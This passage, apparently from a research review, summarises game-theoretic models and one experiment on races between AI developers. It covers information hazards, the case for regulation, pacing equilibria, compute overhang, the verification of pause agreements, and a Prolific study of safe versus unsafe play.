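Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm. Keeping teams from knowing about their rivals can also be safer, depending on enmity and on how much skill matters. In the private case, a very careless winner must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the teams are weak. In the public case, the winner can be very careless whenever the top two teams are close in skill. As skill becomes more important, the chance that all the teams are weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close. With two teams and a large μ, doubling μ cuts the private risk to about a quarter and the public risk only to about half.

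In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Frontier developers now sell products that their rivals can test, so the public-information case probably fits better. Returning to secrecy would make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

All the teams could gain if they were able to commit to full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper about companies promising in advance to share exceptional profits, uses the same model to calculate what a team can expect before it knows its position in the race. The calculation multiplies the average safety level by the team's average payoff from a success, whoever achieves it. With two teams, enmity 0.5, μ of 1 and public information, each team expects about 0.44. If both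 could commit to full safety, each would expect 0.75.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent with no information, from 33 to 67 percent in the private case, and from 42 to 67 percent in the public case. The exception is the private case when skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because a weak team is then very unlikely to be the best of five.

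Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which developers gain little by cutting corners. A sponsor thus has reason to consider how much developers would gain by cutting corners under each approach, as well as how dangerous the technology itself is.

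### When the weaker team can win

In the public case, the runner-up is more reckless than the leader. When the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the runner-up takes no precautions. This does no harm, but only because the team with the higher score always wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome of the race. Two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 73 percent of the time when *m* is 5 and 88 percent when it is 10. In the limit as *m* grows, the state with the higher score always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

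More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know about each other. In one set of simulations, with enmity 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6, and safer below that. So openness could help early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what works, and be harmful near the end.

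Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because nobody can measure decisiveness directly and the researchers chose their cases to show each effect.

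They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a losing team may run dangerous tests of its own. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. With two teams, no information, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, each team's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 if the loser's care counted as much as the winner's.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask which of two states risks deploying a technology early when waiting would make it safer. Both states gradually learn about the technology, and in each period they can wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version a state knows how to build is the most dangerous, because the state has had the least time to understand it. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

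A close race is sometimes safer in this model than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, the laggard gambles on deploying it, since waiting may let the leader win. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. A laggard that has caught up can instead deploy something equally powerful that it understands better. A laggard with little chance of winning usually waits, as does one that would not much mind losing.

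They also find that safety research can increase the overall risk. In one example with enmity 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Slightly above 17 percent, the laggard can hold back. A safety improvement that moves the danger from just above that threshold to just below it increases the overall risk because the laggard then deploys. Larger improvements can still make the race safer. Lower enmity never increases the risk in their model, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result. This makes enmity a more dependable target for policy than the size of the lead.

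### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that regulating competing developers to make them more careful helps only within a certain range of risk. In their model, unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. The results below are for a short race in which the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way.

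Two safe developers racing each other share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they get it *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *r*. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > (1 − *r*)*v*, or *r* > 1 − 1/*v*. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it races a safe one.

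If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would do better if all were safe but drift towards being unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, they do better by being unsafe, and regulation reduces their gains. With more teams, the range in which regulation helps widens, since it takes only one unsafe team to win.

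The lower threshold would be a poor guide for policy on transformative AI. A one-in-three chance of disaster looks acceptable in this model because Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses. They also try versions in which the participants share the setback, but these leave the thresholds for a short race unchanged and still omit harm to people outside the race. If an accident could kill or impoverish those people, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

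In longer races, income earned before the final prize matters more, and developers often choose to be safe without regulation. Han and colleagues find that developers can even be too cautious, meaning they would gain more on average if they took more risks.

### A more fragmented industry

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also study the effect of the number of competitors, but in their model firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

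Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI is worse for them on average than never reaching it. Suppose, as an invented example, that being first is worth 10 if all goes well, being second or having nobody build AGI is worth 0, a catastrophe gives everyone −30, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. Being first is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, while letting a rival be first is worth 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 30 = −9. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it first than let a rival do so.

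UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, says this could be why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. They may also sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. The effect of restricting resources such as chips also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources can make a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because some of the extra goes to safety, but makes it more likely when there are many.

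Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if its level passes an unknown threshold. A second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. The case for mergers therefore depends on how the race works, and merging five firms into three could have a different effect from merging two into one.

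In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Gan finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, and tries to estimate how much competition affects speed and risk. Gan assumes that three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. Both racing figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the difference is only as reliable as that scenario. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

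Gan also finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the information hazard because the two models involve different kinds of openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can still overtake them by cutting safety. In Gan's model, they share the capability itself, so a lab that speeds up also speeds up its rivals and gains no lead. Actual open releases are delayed and incomplete, so labs keep some of the incentive to race.

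Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that an advantage to moving first can make firms deploy AI too early. They also find that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, in which case competition can produce too little deployment.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a developer more willing to take care. The first, high trust, is the belief that the other developer will probably take care too. The other four concern the payoffs. Each example in this table changes one payoff in the stag hunt near the start, where a developer needed more than 50 percent trust in its rival.

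| Condition | What it means | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both take care | 3 rises to 4 |
| Low exposure | Taking care alone costs less | 0 rises to 0.5 |
| Low advantage | Hurrying alone gains less | 2 falls to 1 |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both hurry | 1 falls to 0.5 |

Any one of these changes lowers the trust a developer needs from 50 percent to about 33 percent. Changing the payoffs can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which enough trust makes care the better choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 1.5 for hurrying would reduce the payoff for hurrying alone from 4 to 2.5 and the payoff when both hurry from 2 to 0.5. Trust of 50 percent would then be enough. Askell and colleagues see regulation and legal liability as working this way.

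The conditions also explain some of the earlier results. High enmity increases exposure, because a careful developer loses more if its rival wins. A close race increases the advantage of hurrying, because a small cut in safety can change who wins. Trust and payoffs affect each other. A developer that shows it is taking care gives its rivals a reason to do the same, while one caught neglecting safety can make developers trust each other less and less.

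### What a single choice leaves out

In a model with one simultaneous choice, a leader cannot speed up after seeing a rival cut corners, or slow down after a near miss. Nobody can punish a rival that breaks a promise, because the race is already over. Some of the models above relax this a little. Stafford and colleagues let states decide again as they learn more, but a state's choice depends only on what each side currently knows, so it cannot retaliate for past behaviour. Han and colleagues include developers that copy their rival's last move, but these do not change the thresholds in a short race.

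Askell and colleagues think one-shot games make cooperation look harder than it is. When companies interact repeatedly, they can build trust early and have to worry about retaliation later. Models such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) let rivals adjust their speed throughout the race. Repetition helps less if companies cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word, if they neglect safety without realising it, or if AI advances so quickly that they have few chances to respond before somebody wins.

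## Theory: models in which rivals can slow down and respond

A developer risks little by going slowly if it can see its rival speed up and immediately match it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this ability is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government help.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest it can go). A safety threshold, which represents how much capability people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold.

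A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races, and its rival's racing lowers that rate by β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Fudenberg and Koh call keeping level with the threshold "pacing". If both firms pace, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no danger.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, and firms discount the future at a rate *r*. Profits that grow at a rate *x* are then worth 1/(*r* − *x*) times their current annual level, and the hazard has the same effect as extra discounting. For two firms that start on the threshold, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and racing together is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much if

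λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 4 percent a year, pacing is better for both once the hazard reaches 2 percent a year.

Even when both firms would do better by pacing than by racing, pacing may not be an equilibrium, because either firm might still gain by breaking away, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh therefore propose a strategy in which a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If a firm breaks away from a tie, its rival instantly starts racing too, so the first firm gets only the payoff from racing together. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard at which it becomes the better outcome.

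Racing can remain an equilibrium even when the hazard is well above that level. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can still avoid danger for a while by pacing until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, more than it would if the rival slowed down in return, so pacing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds that amount. With α at 10 percent, β at 6 percent and *g* at 0.5, the model has three regions.

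| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

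The middle region resembles a stag hunt. At a hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 6 percent, pacing is worth 25 times current annual profits and racing only 20 times. Even firms that trust each other may race if they start too far above the threshold. With these numbers, they would pause if safety could catch up within about five years, and race otherwise.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces them to 0.8 percent and 2 percent, so at a hazard of 3 percent only pacing would remain. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, so the firms in their model cannot raise *g* by spending more on safety.

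The region where firms only race is unsafe for everyone else. A hazard of 1.5 percent a year means a 14 percent chance of disaster within a decade, and disaster is certain eventually if racing never stops. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits, and they would pace at lower hazards if they also counted the harm to other people. More cooperation does not always mean more safety. In the example with a 3 percent hazard, both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

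### Why competing labs refuse to wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much safety competing labs would give up for speed. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the automation of machine learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists.

Gan adds up the hazard over this period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, because 1 − e^(−1.39) is about 0.75. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers the total. If a month is worth 8.3 percent, it lowers the total by 0.083, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

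Suppose one of three equal labs is deciding whether to take a month longer. Waiting would lower its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less, and it would also put the lab behind in the contest for commercial leadership. Each month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 7.5 percent, and the prize for winning makes up half of what the industry will be worth. The lost ground therefore lowers the lab's payoff by another 7.5 × ⅔ × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. But the lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. It will therefore wait only if the safety gained from a month's delay by all three is worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, of its expected payoff.

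Gan's general formula for this hurdle is *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is how sensitive the contest is to a head start, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Here it gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent.

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. No lab falls behind and the whole reduction in hazard is counted, so the hurdle is only 0.25 percent. Racing labs therefore refuse many delays that would benefit all of them.

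| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with delay capped at 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no cap on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so by month 69 they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Research would therefore continue even at a share of 0.06 percent, which would be more computing power than the labs originally had in total. It is doubtful that anyone would keep paying for such growth while progress was so slow.

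Many of the other figures are assumptions too. Gan took the number of labs and the racing figures from the AI Futures Project, and chose the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set *k* to the value that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter for competition to make labs race this fast, but it cannot show that competition does make them race this fast.

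Besides ordinary impatience, labs race in this model because speed helps them win the prize and because each lab ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds. If Gan removes the prize for speed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the 6 percent chance under the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize for speed then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a safety benefit to make up for any loss in the contest. This is fairly good news for a sponsor, because removing either cause alone closes more than half of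 the gap.

When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent if the contest is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. The claim that the prize is the main cause therefore holds only if the danger is high.

The model cannot always fit its own assumptions. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *k* makes labs settle on spending half their computing power on research, because each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that staying there becomes much less appealing. The model also cannot fit its assumptions if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then race even faster without any prize for speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those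 estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies accept safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because a head start remains as valuable as before. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

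Labs in Gan's model put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into research, leaving nothing for customers, because their payoffs don't include income from customers. Real companies need that income to pay for chips, so they would probably speed up less, and better safety work might help more than the model suggests.

A pledge by one lab would achieve little. If one lab cut its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a rule binding every lab would achieve.

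### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In Gan's model, each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a December 2025 model of a race between two developers who are each ready to deploy AGI. In this race, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to move first.

The AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability *s*. Deploying it costs *I*, and a disaster costs each developer *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

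leader: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *s*)*D*

The follower suffers the disaster too, so *D* cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *sV* exceeds *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

In an invented example, *V* is 50, *s* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. The leader expects a payoff of −10 and the follower −40, so each developer would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If *D* doubles to 400, the expected payoffs fall to −50 and −80, but leading is still better by 30. Tan calls the values of *V* at which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when *D* is 200, and from 12.5 to 112.5 when *D* is 400.

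The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If both developers in the example waited, each would get 0, and neither would want to deploy for an expected −10. Tan assumes the race is already under way and each developer expects its rival to rush. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that holds back can keep its rival holding back too, so a greater danger makes pacing easier. Tan's cancellation is therefore convincing only if developers believe someone will deploy soon whatever they do.

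The size of the disaster matters again if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival, but now a larger disaster makes the race worse. Suppose each developer in the example thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Leading is then better by 50 instead of 30, and by 70 if *D* is 400. Tan infers that a limited disaster, which some people hope would serve as a warning, could make such developers hurry more.

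Tan considers two ways to change the payoffs. If the leader lost an extra 2*D* (400 in the first example) from a misaligned AGI, developers would wait until *V* reached 112.5. At that point the expected gain outweighs the harm to both developers, though this still omits the harm to everyone else. Giving the follower about 44 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Tan acknowledges that no company could put up collateral for a global catastrophe, but smaller penalties would still raise the *V* at which developers deploy.

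### When delay makes AI safer

Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan derived this rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that outside assessments and a cap on each company's risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

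A pause removes step risk, but state risk from existing systems remains. By Gan's formulas, the hazard from keeping the most capable AI in use is about 0.2 percent a month at the start of takeoff, about 5 percent three months before the end, and about 60 percent at the end. A year's pause at the start adds less than 0.02 to the total hazard and removes about 0.9. A pause in the last days of takeoff would add far more danger than it removed, because little risk would be left for it to remove.

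Two models by Fudenberg and Koh differ on whether a pause ends the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI above the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both firms stop. The first assumption fits the risk of an AI already in use escaping control, and the second fits the risk of accidents in training a new one.

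The timing of a slowdown also matters when a foreign rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind the first. If the rival is ignored, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the rival keeps racing, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the rival catch up.

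Such a cap can also conflict with a promise to limit the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both only if it knows the lowest plausible productivity of safety research. Suppose a system carries a hazard of 5 percent a month and the cap is 1 percent. At the learning rate above, safety research needs about 19 months to reach the cap. If research is half as productive, it needs 37 months and would miss a two-year deadline.

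Chips also pile up during a pause and can make research faster when it resumes, an effect often called a compute overhang. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. By the model's formulas, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months lasts about 11 after a 12-month pause, so the pause delays its end by only about five months. The 40 percent figure leaves this out because Gan's calculation holds computing power constant during the pause.

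The overhang also lets a country that cheats catch up faster. At first, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It takes longer than six months because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After both countries have paused for a year, a secret programme could catch up in 8.6 months. After a two-year pause it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap would be unchanged.

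Gan works out how long an agreement to pause could last if the time available to catch a cheat keeps shrinking. In the example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more monitoring as the time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. All the payoffs and costs are invented, so these results are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

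The benefit of pausing together also depends on what happens after the first country finishes. A joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country's AI ends the danger everywhere, but a 79 percent chance if the second country must still go through its own takeoff. Nothing else in these models changes the value of a pause as much, and there is no experience from which to judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

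### What rivals learn about each other

Openness makes the race safer in some of these models and more dangerous in others.

| Model | What rivals learn | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Often more dangerous |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How advanced each firm's unreleased AI is | Safer |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other firm has stopped | Safer with enough trust, otherwise mixed |
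| Gan, on competing labs | Everything the others discover about capabilities | Safer |
| Tan | How close the other is to deployment | Safer early on, more dangerous near the end |

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep adjusting their pace, and when they are open about their work, each can quickly see whether the other is still holding back. If firms can hide new AI models until release, a firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival reacts.

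How much this matters depends on the danger. With the earlier figures and a hazard of 3 percent, firms can sustain pacing unless they can hide their models for more than about nine years. At 2.1 percent, just above the level where pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit is about ten months. Above 5 percent, they can sustain pacing however long they hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

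In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed. Fast news solves this if each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly, but it can backfire if each suspects that the other will never stop.

In one of the paper's examples, racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster each year, if the model's unit of time is a year. Each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The two can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each does better by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is shorter than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile,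 because a willing rival will soon follow. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even though a large one would help.

Gan's labs slow down for two reasons if they publish every discovery immediately. A lab loses the chance to get ahead, and its research moves the whole industry closer to danger, so it has to weigh all of the hazard it adds. But publication would also help foreign rivals, which this model leaves out.

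Tan expects verification to ease a race when it reveals that a developer's rival is years from success, since the developer can then take its time. Near the end of the race, a lagging developer may learn through verification that it is about to lose everything, and be tempted to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan argues this informally rather than deriving it from the model, but it follows naturally from the winner taking the whole prize. Sharing the prize would weaken the temptation to deploy early.

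An inspector could tell rivals that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without telling them how its AI works or how close it is to deployment. Rivals would then have a reason to hold back, and they would learn less that could help them catch up or tempt them into a final sprint.

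## Experiments and surveys: how people and AI models behave in races, and what experts believe

In the models above, developers work out their best move and make it, but real people hesitate, copy each other and misjudge odds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which several hundred paid participants played an AI race game.

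### A race for two players

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned a few points each round, listed with the row player's points first.

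| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player more in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players don't know which will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

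At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the participant's group. Players who tie face the same danger, but a player who loses the race faces none.

Here is an invented race with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

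| Round | A | B | Steps so far (A, B) | Points this round (A, B) | Setback risk so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0%, 0% |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.4 | 0%, 30% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.5, 4 | 2, 2 | 20%, 40% |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5, 5 | 2.4, 0.6 | 30%, 30% |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5, 6 | 2.4, 0.6 | 36%, 24% |

B gets half a step ahead in round 2. A responds by playing Unsafe in round 3, but B plays Unsafe again and keeps its lead. B then plays Safe to bring its risk down, which lets A draw level and overtake. If the race ends there, A has 108.4 points (about £2.17) and a 36 percent chance of losing them all. B keeps 6.6 points, or 13 pence. If it continues, B could draw level by playing Unsafe in round 6 while A plays Safe.

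If both players had to choose one action and stick to it, their average points would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because Unsafe is better for each player and for both together. At 60 and 90 percent the race is a stag hunt.

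But players could switch between rounds, which makes constant Safe play easy to beat. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe after that finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe. The winner's risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so choosing Unsafe once earns the player about 99 points on average instead of 59.

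### What people did

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. They measured that appetite by offering each participant six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The results supported neither prediction.

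They added the 10 percent group later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted. Participants in that group played Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction, in the main analysis sample). People seem to have reacted to the difference between a small risk and a large one, but not between a large risk and a very large one. If developers behaved the same way, evidence that a serious danger was even more serious would do little to slow them. This is less hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which a greater hazard makes firms more willing to hold back.

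The paper's title comes from additional, unplanned analyses. Their clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of switching to about 65 percent. However, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and is no longer quite significant (p = 0.057) in the preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be a difference between pairs.

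The evidence that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were lower by about a quarter for each step of lead in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (p = 0.113). But when participants had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to isolate, because a player who often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to be ahead. This experiment did not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though that is a reasonable hypothesis for the next experiment to test.

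The experiment also did not test whether competition makes people less careful, which would require a comparison group with no rival or with less to gain from beating one. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they varied only the risk and kept the pressure the same for everyone.

Only a winner can suffer the setback, which also makes it unlike an AI disaster. Suppose that in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one player always chooses Unsafe and the other plays Safe once and then Unsafe. The second player loses by half a step but is certain to keep 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8. In Tan's model, by contrast, a disaster also hits the follower, so a company cannot protect itself by losing.

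A company with billions at stake also has investors to satisfy, staff who can object and regulators to answer to, and it can talk to its rivals. Any of these might make it more or less careful than a participant playing for £2, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Language models in the same race

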